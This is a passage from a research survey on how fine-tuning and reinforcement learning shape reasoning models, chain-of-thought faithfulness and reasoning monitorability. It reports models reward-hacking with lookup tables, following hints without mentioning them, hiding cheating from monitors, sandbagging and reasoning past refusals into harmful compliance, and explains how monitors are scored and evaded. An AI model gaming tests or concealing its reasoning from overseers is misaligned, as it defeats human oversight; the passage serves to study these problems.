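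Further training also improved the content of the reasoning. After 40 updates, the model derives an equation it can't solve on one geometry problem, writes several times that it is stuck and never tries a simpler approach. After 640 updates, it makes an arithmetic error on the same problem, finds the error by solving the problem a second way and corrects the step.

Repetition seems to matter more than the number of updates. Ren and colleagues compared two training runs, each with 640 small updates. Eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on science, compared with 46.8% for one pass over all 20,480. Sixteen passes over the full set did no harm as long as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell during training. Performance dropped broadly only when they doubled the learning rate and kept it constant.

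The dip and recovery also appeared with DeepSeek-R1's solutions and with several other models. Training on programming solutions instead of mathematics raised the AIME score to 60.3%, so transfer also works from programming to mathematics. But long training restores other abilities less dependably than reasoning. After all eight passes, the instruction-following score of Granite 4.1 8B, an IBM model, had fallen from 55.2% to 42.3%, and that of InternLM2.5 20B from 51.1% to 46.9%, although both models improved greatly in science and programming.

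### Which part of a solution transfers

Ren and colleagues next varied the training data. In the first set, they deleted the long exploration from each solution and kept the short write-up that follows it. The second set used the same questions with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, which are often brief and sometimes skip steps. The third had no conventional mathematics problems, only long traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 7 and 25 can reach 46 with 25 + 3 × 7.

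| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| Long traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same solutions without the traces | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long traces from Countdown | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

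(One of the paper's tables puts the untrained model's science score at 44.1%, which would make the gains there slightly smaller.)

Training on the Countdown game raised the AIME score by 27 points, while training on real mathematics solutions without their reasoning traces raised it by about two. Countdown traces contain hardly any mathematical knowledge, but they show a model trying something, checking it and going back. Ren and colleagues conclude that this procedure is a large part of what transfers. The comparison doesn't rule out that some of the gain came from writing more before answering. The benefit also depends on what the model already knows. InternLM2.5 20B, which started out much weaker at mathematics, improved only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME after the same Countdown training.

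The human-written solutions lowered all four scores, and longer training recovered little or none of the loss. A researcher who had trained only on these solutions would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise. Training on NuminaMath also lowered the average score of the 32B model that Ye and colleagues tested. Peng and colleagues found that SFT on theorem statements did carry over. On AGIEval-Math, a set of competition problems not used in training, it raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 27.6% to 35.8%, while SFT on ordinary solutions lowered the score to 25.1%.

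### Models that learn the length and not the skill

Training on the same 20,480 solutions did not help a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. After eight passes, its score had fallen from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500, from 9.1% to 7.0% on programming and from 14.3% to 9.4% on science. Its responses to science questions had grown from 3,800 to 28,200 tokens each. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the length limit.

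Ren and colleagues compared how well the 1.7B and 14B models predicted the teacher's text after training. The larger model's advantage was greatest at words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where the reasoning changes direction. The smaller model had apparently learned many of the calculations but not when to reconsider them. The analysis covers only 11 solutions, but the benchmark scores are consistent with it.

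The small model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%, so Ren and colleagues are slightly too harsh in describing its gains as marginal or negative on every test. The 4B and 8B models' scores fell and then recovered, but they gained less than the 14B model.

### Reasoning past a refusal

Long traces had a drawback that none of these scores measure. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. They counted an attack as successful when the model fully complied. They also counted how often the model complied after generating a justification, such as that the request was "for educational purposes".

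| Qwen3-14B-Base | Successful attacks | Responses with self-justification |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| After SFT without traces | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| After SFT with long traces | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The training data was all mathematics, and the two sets had the same questions and final solutions, so the long traces must account for most of the loss. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to persist through obstacles and now treats its own reluctance as an obstacle, which they also call a form of generalisation. During training with traces, self-justification and successful attacks rose together, with a correlation of 0.98. Without traces there was no such relationship, so the justifying phrases alone don't seem to be enough to produce harmful answers.

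These were base models, which had not yet learned to refuse the way a commercial assistant does, so the result shows the loss of a fairly weak tendency to refuse. Ren and colleagues report no safety scores for reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding only answers would have avoided the problem. They cite two 2025 studies that found similar behaviour in other reasoning models.

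### Did either side get a fair trial?

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same mathematics questions for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, scoring 66.0% against 19.7% on AIME and 63.3% against 51.2% on science. Results for other abilities were mixed. Ren and colleagues warn against concluding that SFT is better in general, because they did not match the total computation and reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings.

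Comparing their results with those of Huan and colleagues strengthens the warning. Both groups started from the same model and trained it on mathematics.

| Training | Study | AIME 2024 | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Huan and colleagues | 52.0% | 55.9% | 42.3% |
| SFT | Ren and colleagues | 66.0% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | Huan and colleagues | 55.7% | 57.7% | 70.0% |
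| Reinforcement learning | Ren and colleagues, better run on AIME | 19.7% | 51.2% | 65.9% |

The AIME scores for reinforcement learning differ by 36 points between the two studies, far more than the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning in the first study. Each group got its better result from the method it had set up more successfully. The questions and scoring also differed, so the table can't show which group did better, but it does show that a single comparison can establish little about SFT or reinforcement learning in general.

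### Giving SFT as many attempts as reinforcement learning

Most comparisons of SFT and RL use the same questions but very different amounts of training text. For example, GRPO with eight rollouts per question trains on eight attempts at each question, while SFT typically uses one correct solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much this difference matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics questions and averaged its scores on twelve general reasoning tests, which covered subjects including planning, medicine and everyday physics.

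The solutions used for SFT came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the Qwen2.5-7B model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Examples for SFT | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 43.8 |
| One correct solution per question, Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| One correct solution per question, RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
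| Matched number of attempts, Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| Matched number of attempts, RL-trained model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| Matched number of attempts, 90% RL-trained model and 10% Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | 44.4 |

SFT on one solution per question matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but fell well short on general reasoning. It caught up when trained on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, provided that the attempts came from the RL-trained model. The mixture results are safer to treat as ties than as wins. The 90/10 mixture leads by only 0.6 points, about one standard error, and Hou and colleagues trained each version once. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was 50/50, and it beat reinforcement learning by 0.1 points.

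About 98,600 of the 138,264 attempts had wrong answers, and SFT trained the model to reproduce them in full. This apparently did no harm. When Hou and colleagues replaced some 10,000 wrong attempts with correct ones, the score was 43.4 instead of 43.7. They also had two Qwen models check 10,000 wrong attempts from each source, and the models rated the intermediate steps entirely or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases.

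Hou and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, more passes over fewer attempts did worse than fewer passes over more attempts. This doesn't directly conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition was better than variety, because they compared repeated solutions with solutions to other questions, while Hou and colleagues added other attempts at the same questions. The solutions Hou and colleagues used were also shorter, and possibly easier to learn in a single pass.

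### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues think that the extra attempts help by showing the model unusual ways to solve a problem. They had a Qwen model label the methods in each attempt and ended up with 138, from modular arithmetic to colouring arguments. A set with one solution per question from the RL-trained model included 101 of these methods at least 100 times each, while a set with eight attempts per question included 132. To test their idea, they trained a model on attempts that used only the common methods. On MMLU-Pro, the number of correct responses that used a rare method fell from 108 to 40.

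This shows that the training attempts influence which methods the model later uses. Hou and colleagues don't report this model's average score, so it's unclear how much of the gain in general reasoning depends on those attempts.

They also prove a result for a model with a single attention layer, where each question has K correct methods. After SFT, the model handles a new problem that needs a particular method if that method made up at least 1/log K of the training data. If the share was 1/K or less, the model is right at most half the time. After reinforcement learning, it handles every method. For K = 100, the two thresholds are 22% and 1%. Because the shares can't total more than 100%, at most four of the 100 methods can reach the higher threshold, and the theorem doesn't cover shares between the two. The reinforcement learning in the proof is also unusually powerful. It uses the exact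 probability of every correct answer and starts from a model that treats all the methods alike, whereas an actual model learns from a few attempts and may never sample a rare method.

Three of the twelve tests account for about four fifths of the average gain from reinforcement learning, and the untrained model did very badly on two of them. It scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, so guessing would do about as well. Ren and colleagues measured 34.8% for the same model. After SFT on one solution per question from Qwen3-14B, the score was 1.1%. Much of what looks like general reasoning here may be the ability to give answers the scoring program can read. On several other tests, including those of everyday physics and medical knowledge, reinforcement learning changed the score by a point or less.

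### The objective, or the data that come with it?

When SFT used the same number of attempts from the RL-trained model, the two methods scored 43.7 and 43.8, so the difference between the formulas had little effect by itself, at least on this model. The source of the text had a much larger effect, since SFT on the same number of attempts from Qwen3-14B scored only 36.7.

About 124,000 of the attempts in the winning mixture came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, so this doesn't mean that SFT could have replaced reinforcement learning. SFT copied a result that reinforcement learning had produced first, much as the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did. Without the improved model's attempts, the best SFT version with a matched number of attempts would have been the one that scored 36.7.

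The choice of objective still matters because it determines where the training text comes from. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, which keeps changes to the model small. GRPO also learns mostly from questions of medium difficulty. A trainer can imitate both features in SFT by collecting solutions close to what the model would write and by filtering the questions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes such filtering for models that read images as well as text. Models forget less under reinforcement learning, but SFT can partly share this advantage if it uses similar data.

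Most of the other failures depend on choices a trainer can change. One pass over the data was too little for long traces, poor solutions hurt regardless of the budget, and a 1.7B model could not make much use of good ones. SFT is more prone to such mistakes because someone has to choose the solutions in advance, and they may suit the student model badly. The increase in harmful answers does not fit this pattern, because it followed otherwise successful training on the same long traces that improved the model's reasoning.

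## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A written reasoning path can be correct, the model can use it to produce its answer, and a reader may be able to check the answer from it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

On the parity problem with the list 1, 0, 1, 1, one model writes "odd, odd, even, odd" and answers "odd". The steps are correct and easy to check, but the list is so short that the model could have computed the answer before it wrote anything. Another model writes "odd, even, odd, odd" and copies its answer from the last word. That path produced the answer, although two of its entries are false. A model could also write "count the 1s and see whether the total is odd", which is true, but a reader who can't see the list can't use it to find the answer.

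Readers can judge from the text whether the steps are correct and clear. Finding out whether the model used them takes an experiment.

### Cutting, altering and hinting

One experiment cuts the path short and makes the model answer. If the answer stays the same however much is missing, the model probably didn't need the steps. Another experiment changes a step and lets the model continue. In the parity example, a researcher could replace "even" after the third digit with "odd". The final answer will then change from "odd" to "even" if the model works from its written state, and stay "odd" if the model doesn't use it.

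Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. On one question, the written steps clearly determined the answer. In that question, 30% of people own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of people own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

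They mattered much less on other questions. The last two columns of the table show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or added a mistake.

| Test | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
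| MMLU (many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model could evidently answer easy science questions without writing out steps. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model's answer can depend on its reasoning without becoming much more accurate. Larger models' answers depended less on the steps. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model.

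An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored its written steps, though. A model that can do the last step of a calculation without writing it out will give the same answer when that step is missing, even if it needed all the earlier ones. Lanham and colleagues could not independently check how the model reached its answers, and they treat each test as ruling out one kind of failure rather than proving faithfulness.

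Hint tests check whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts whose worked examples favoured a particular answer. The model gave that answer, but its reasoning offered a different explanation and never mentioned the examples. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) planted hints for newer reasoning models. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that those models also often used the hints without mentioning them.

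Models differ widely in how often their written reasoning acknowledges what influenced the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) added hints to graduate-level science questions and looked only at cases where the hint changed the answer. Four commercial models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These figures cover only the hints that the researchers planted, and reasoning that acknowledges a hint may still omit other influences.

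### Right answers after scrambled steps

Sceptics argue that the content of the steps may hardly matter. The simplest evidence for this would be a model that does better after writing meaningless filler. Ordinary models don't seem to improve this way. Wei and colleagues saw no benefit from dots, and Lanham and colleagues found none on any of their eight tests, even with strings of dots as long as the longest reasoning. But Pfau and colleagues (2024) found that, on artificial tasks, filler can help a model that has learned to use it. A model can therefore do useful computation that doesn't appear in the text it writes.

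Training on damaged paths provides stronger evidence. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in each manatee. Because the problems are generated from known dependencies between quantities, a program can check each written step. The researchers trained the models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. The models differed only in the paths included with their training problems: valid solutions, solutions to unrelated problems, solutions whose opening sentences had shuffled tokens, or no solutions. The table shows how many answers were correct.

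| Paths in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All sentences scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From an unrelated problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

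None of the models trained on scrambled or unrelated paths wrote a valid one. Yet the model trained with the lightest scrambling did as well as the one trained on valid solutions, even on problems longer than those in its training data. With 30% of sentences scrambled, the model still did far better than one that wrote no steps. Puduppully and colleagues cite similar findings from maze planning and question answering, where models reached correct answers through invalid steps.

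The results are less damaging than they look. The model scored 81.7% with unrelated paths and 87.6% with no path at all, so the unrelated steps added nothing, and the model was presumably solving the shorter problems directly. On problems beyond its training range, it did about as well as a program that always answers zero, which is right about 15% of the time.

The scrambled paths helped, but they still carried meaning. The scrambled opening contained the right names and values, and every sentence after it was intact, so the model could write out most of the calculation normally. Accuracy collapsed as more of the path was scrambled. The experiment shows that steps can be useful without being readable or valid throughout, but it doesn't show that any text would work. Puduppully and colleagues also stress that they did not measure whether the steps reflect the model's internal computation.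 They trained their models only on these problems, whereas an ordinary language model writes its reasoning in a language it has learned from a vast amount of meaningful text.

The model trained only on valid solutions reliably produced valid steps only on problems of familiar length, which is a more serious warning for anyone who supplies reasoning paths. The share of its correct answers that came with an invalid path was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. In about half of the invalid paths at 23 operations, a reader could not find an error without going back to the problem, typically because a step used the wrong quantity but did the arithmetic correctly. Some of these errors were harmless, since the program rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even when it has the same value as the right one.

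### What answer-only training does to the steps

Outcome rewards do not directly encourage a model to use its written steps or make them clear. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues measured how the use and clarity of these steps change during RLVR.

Their measure of use is called causal importance. They cut a path of T tokens after every token k and record p_k, the probability that the model then gives to the answer it originally gave. With the full path, that probability is p_T. The score is

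(1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. If the model is already sure of its answer at the first token, the score is close to zero. If the answer has almost no chance for the first half of the path and is almost certain afterwards, the score is about half its maximum.

This measure can understate the importance of early steps. A model might need its first few steps to find the answer and then generate a thousand tokens checking it. Those tokens would make the average low, even though the answer depended on the early steps.

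Sufficiency measures how clear the steps are. A program removes the answer from the path, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to recover it twice, once from the question and the path together and once from the path alone. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if not. A path that shows a grid of numbers after each change should score 1. A path that contains only "mirror the grid, then crop it" should score 0, because nobody can follow those instructions without the original grid. The test is lenient enough that a path can pass with steps missing.

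Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with GRPO on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles, calculations and manipulations of text or grids. During training, causal importance decreased on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning that cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference to the answer. In the most extreme example, Llama 3.2 3B was trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, and its entire reasoning became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

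The scores did not fall on the remaining tasks, roughly half of the total. On the hardest problems in MATH, RLVR raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Tasks that started with higher scores tended to finish with higher ones, as expected from a method that strengthens what a model already does.

To see whether the unused steps were needed, Yu and colleagues trained the model again to answer without writing any. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, this version was about five percentage points more accurate than the one that wrote steps. On the other tasks, the version that wrote steps was more accurate by 18 points. So the model stopped using the steps mainly on tasks it had learned to do without them. However, a reader who sees a correct answer below several lines of reasoning can't easily tell whether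 the model used those steps.

### Supplying traces or changing the reward

The model's shortcuts were not the best way to solve these tasks. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions, fine-tuned the model on the reasoning in those solutions but not on the answers, then ran RLVR as before.

| Traces used in SFT | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
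|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | About 0.18 to 0.28 | About 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Without SFT, accuracy levelled off at around 30%. With the larger sets of traces it reached roughly 50% to 63%. The model could therefore benefit from written steps on these tasks, but answer-only training had not led it to useful ones. (SFT on traces also made Llama's steps support its answers more often, as Rahman and colleagues found.)

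Sixty-four examples is very few compared with the tens of thousands that many recipes use. They were probably enough because each task has a single procedure for the model to learn to write out, such as showing the grid after every operation. A varied set of mathematics problems would presumably need more.

Yu and colleagues also tried adding one of the two scores to the outcome reward, with no expert traces. A rollout's reward was then

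r = r_answer + score

where the score was either its sufficiency or a cheaper version of its causal importance, measured at ten points along the path. Rewarding either score usually raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model might earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning. To check for this, the researchers removed restatements of the question from the paths and scored them again, and an improvement remained.

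This reward scores the reasoning path without specifying what the steps should be. It can make a model use and explain a method it already sometimes finds, but it provides no information about the task. The added reward did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero, and supplied traces have a clear advantage on those tasks.

### When the model can look at a picture

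Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can bypass their written reasoning by answering from the picture. Zhao and colleagues tested five of these models, which other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on questions about counting and the positions of objects. When the researchers made the models skip their reasoning, accuracy often changed by less than two percentage points. On one test that requires several steps, skipping the reasoning raised the accuracy of one model, SpaceR, from 54.4% to 60.5%.

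Zhao and colleagues then had the models continue from a misleading first thought, such as a false statement about which side of an object faces the camera. Many answers were wrong, but some models followed the false reasoning to a wrong conclusion and then gave the correct answer. The researchers call this unfaithful because the answer contradicts the reasoning. They use "faithfulness" only for this kind of agreement and don't test whether the steps cause the answer. Ignoring a bad path is a strength for someone who only wants the right answer, and the models that resisted misleading text best were also the least consistent.

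To measure the effect of training, the researchers ran GRPO on about 47,000 questions about spatial relations and counting, adding geometry problems in some runs. Accuracy rose, but consistency between reasoning and answer generally fell. Including misleading and helpful captions in the training data made the model more robust to false captions but didn't stop the decline in consistency. Results varied so much between repeated runs that the effect of any one dataset is uncertain.

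Rewarding the model only when its answer was both correct and consistent with its reasoning preserved consistency. The method stopped working when combined with the added captions and opening thoughts. Some of these were correct, so the model could easily get the full reward by following them, and it learned to do that instead of checking the picture. Yu and colleagues report more encouraging results with added rewards, but their tasks offered no such shortcut.

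When Zhao and colleagues tested the stronger models o3, o4-mini and two Gemini models, the answers agreed with the reasoning much more often than in weaker models, even after misleading text. OpenAI and Google don't publish their full training methods, so outsiders can't tell whether supplied paths, better rewards or greater ability is responsible.

### Blocking the route around the steps

Jia and colleagues tried to make models use their reasoning without changing the reward or supplying any traces. They think of the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A as points between which information flows. In faithful reasoning it goes from P to C to A. In a shortcut it goes straight from P to A. They set out three requirements for a faithful chain of thought:

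- Sufficiency: C leaves little uncertainty about A. In symbols, the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once C is known, P provides almost no further information about A, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing C would change A.

A hint that alters the answer without appearing in the reasoning violates completeness. (The measure that Yu and colleagues call sufficiency is closer to completeness in this scheme, because it asks whether seeing the question changes the verifier's answer.)

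Jia and colleagues estimate completeness and necessity by computing how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each earlier token, then comparing the prompt's share of the total sensitivity with the reasoning's share. These shares correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful than the R1-distilled model in the hint test, while a measure based on removing the reasoning entirely reversed the order. But with only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

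Their remedy changes the parameter update. Ordinary GRPO also reinforces the answer tokens, and since these can draw directly on the prompt, training may strengthen the shortcut along with the reasoning. In CoT Gradient, the most reliable of their four methods, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update. Another method blocks the answer tokens' direct access to the prompt during the update. The model still generates its attempts normally and earns the same rewards.

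These methods were tested on tasks where a model can earn reward by cheating. In one experiment, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems that came with the hint "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number, which was correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary GRPO, the model learned to follow the hint and seldom mentioned it. With each of the four changes to the update, it mentioned the hint much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong.

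In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. They soon learned to write a lookup table of the expected outputs. Nearly all of their programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. Models trained with CoT Gradient cheated in this way too, but they usually revealed the lookup table in their reasoning, while models trained with ordinary GRPO almost never did.

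The benefit carried over to a Qwen model that had trained on mathematics without any hints. When the researchers later added wrong hints, models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary GRPO followed them about equally often. The hint appeared in the reasoning in about 90% of those cases after CoT Gradient, but appeared less often as training went on with ordinary GRPO.

However, the models' reasoning reveals only a limited amount. In the example that Jia and colleagues print from the program-repair test, the model writes that the code doesn't handle certain inputs, announces a corrected version and then writes out the whole lookup table, which the answer repeats. A reader can spot the cheat, and an automatic judge did too, but the model still presents it as a repair. Writing a draft of the answer in the reasoning makes the answer depend on the reasoning, which satisfies the measures without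 explaining why the model cheated.

### More faithful or only more explicit?

The same doubt applies to supplied paths. Yu and colleagues asked o3-mini for solutions that a student could learn from and that a verifier could use to work out the answer. A model trained on such solutions can be expected to write clear ones, so the rise in sufficiency is weak evidence of faithfulness.

The rise in causal importance is better evidence that the written steps produce the answer, especially since accuracy rose too. If the model had added the new steps while still relying on the old shortcut, there would be no reason to expect better accuracy. Most likely, the model switched to a method that it carries out in the written steps, which made its reasoning more faithful without making the model more open about shortcuts. If it later finds a faster way to get the reward, nothing in the supplied traces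 will make it disclose that.

Evidence from larger models gives less support to the idea that the written steps produce the answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to detect when a model settles on its answer. At the end of each written step, they converted the model's internal state directly into token probabilities and counted the model as settled once the correct answer had a probability above 30%. They also checked whether the answer had already appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps across nine open models and seven tests.

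The study compares three ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Agreement between the text and the model's internal answer at each step was 10.6 percentage points lower in the distilled version at 32 billion parameters, 5.6 points higher at 14 billion and almost the same at 7 billion, so training on R1's long traces had no consistent effect. A single test accounts for most of the drop at 32 billion. The distilled 32B model solved 98.3% of the problems in ProsQA, a planning test, but its text and internal state agreed on only 32.9% of steps.

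In 58% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues detected, the model kept writing while its internal probability hardly moved. They interpret most of these steps as a performance after the model has decided. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy practically unchanged, which supports this interpretation. But the probability can stay steady at a low level as well as a high one, so some of these steps may come before any decision. Only 1.4% of the mismatches fall into the category for clear early commitment, although a long response has many more chances to register an uneventful step than an early commitment.

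These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Yu and colleagues. The o3-mini traces were short procedures in which each line supplied the input for the next. R1's traces contain a lot of checking, and a student that copies them will also learn to keep writing after it has found the answer.

A student can also learn to calculate only the quantities a question requires by imitating its examples, and this could look like planning. Puduppully and colleagues' models did so in 99.9% of their paths at 15 operations after training on minimal solutions, but in only 40.2% after training on solutions that calculated everything in the problem. When the researchers kept a problem's text but asked about a different quantity, the model trained on minimal solutions sometimes continued towards the original one.

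Supplied structure seems most likely to make the answer depend on the written steps when it stops the model from reaching the answer without them. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes into reasoning produced by ordinary chain of thought and by prompts that split a question into smaller ones. The final answer changed least often with ordinary chain of thought, more often when the model wrote and answered the smaller questions in a single text, and most often when it answered each of them separately. A model that sees only a small part of the problem has less opportunity to guess the final answer and write towards it.

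## Whether grading the reasoning makes it less informative

AI companies check their models' reasoning for misbehaviour, usually with a second model called a monitor. If a coding agent writes that it can't fix a bug and will get the tests to pass some other way, the monitor can flag this even when the finished code looks fine. This works only if the agent keeps writing such things down.

Grading the reasoning can discourage a model from mentioning in it that it is cheating. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task under GRPO and cheats in all of them, but mentions the cheating in only two. If the grader reads the reasoning and scores those two 0 and the others 1, the two get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI showed in 2025 that models trained against a monitor can keep misbehaving while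 their reasoning no longer reveals it. The company therefore tries to keep its graders from seeing the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

Process reward models grade the same text, but for whether each step is correct. People defend both practices on safety grounds, yet the two are in tension. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to judge the process because models can game outcomes, but models can also game process grades.

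In Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal, the written steps are the work itself, while a monitor treats them as evidence of work that may happen partly outside the text. In long multiplication, penalising a wrong partial product pushes the model towards the right one, which it needs for the answer. But if the model writes "I can't derive this, so I'll pick the most likely option", a step grader may penalise that sentence. The model can then leave the sentence out and still guess, so a monitor loses the evidence that the answer was a guess.

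The step-grading experiments covered earlier measured accuracy and faulty reasoning but not whether a monitor could still detect misbehaviour, so they don't settle whether grading steps for correctness makes the reasoning less informative.

### How monitorability is scored

Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict or detect what the model does. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that it requires less than faithfulness. A model doing a long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is then an incomplete record of its computation, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow it.

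The OpenAI team uses three types of test, which *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) briefly defines. In all three, the monitor sees the reasoning but not the final answer.

- Intervention tests run a question with and without an outside influence, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the influence mattered.
- Process tests check whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve the task.
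- Outcome-property tests check whether the reasoning predicts something about the response, such as whether it contains a cheat.

The main score, called g-mean², is

sensitivity × specificity

where sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of cheats and clears 90% of honest attempts scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

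Intervention tests also have to establish that the hint affected the model's answers. If the hint raises the share of a particular wrong answer from 20% to 70%, its effect is 0.5. If it has no effect, there is nothing for the monitor to detect, and the question shouldn't count. But with only 30 samples per condition, chance alone makes the effect look positive on about half of the questions where it is zero. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 samples to decide whether a question counts and the other 12 to score it.

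The correction removed an apparent fall in monitorability late in a training run, on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, and the monitor had lost points for not detecting sandbagging that hadn't occurred.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler measure. A language model rates each path for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). They recommend using it alongside tests with deliberately evasive models.

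### The 2026 disclosures

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had received the models' reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, all of which it had already released. It found the problem with a new automated scan. OpenAI's analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against grading reasoning because it expects that enough of this grading would damage monitorability.

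A month earlier, in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had disclosed that a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Mythos, it affected only operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which are trained to predict which responses people prefer. This is more worrying than passing the reasoning to an answer check that doesn't use it.

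Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance, so Mythos was not hiding information it needed in its exact wording, at least in mathematics. However, the test can't detect reasoning that the model did not write down.

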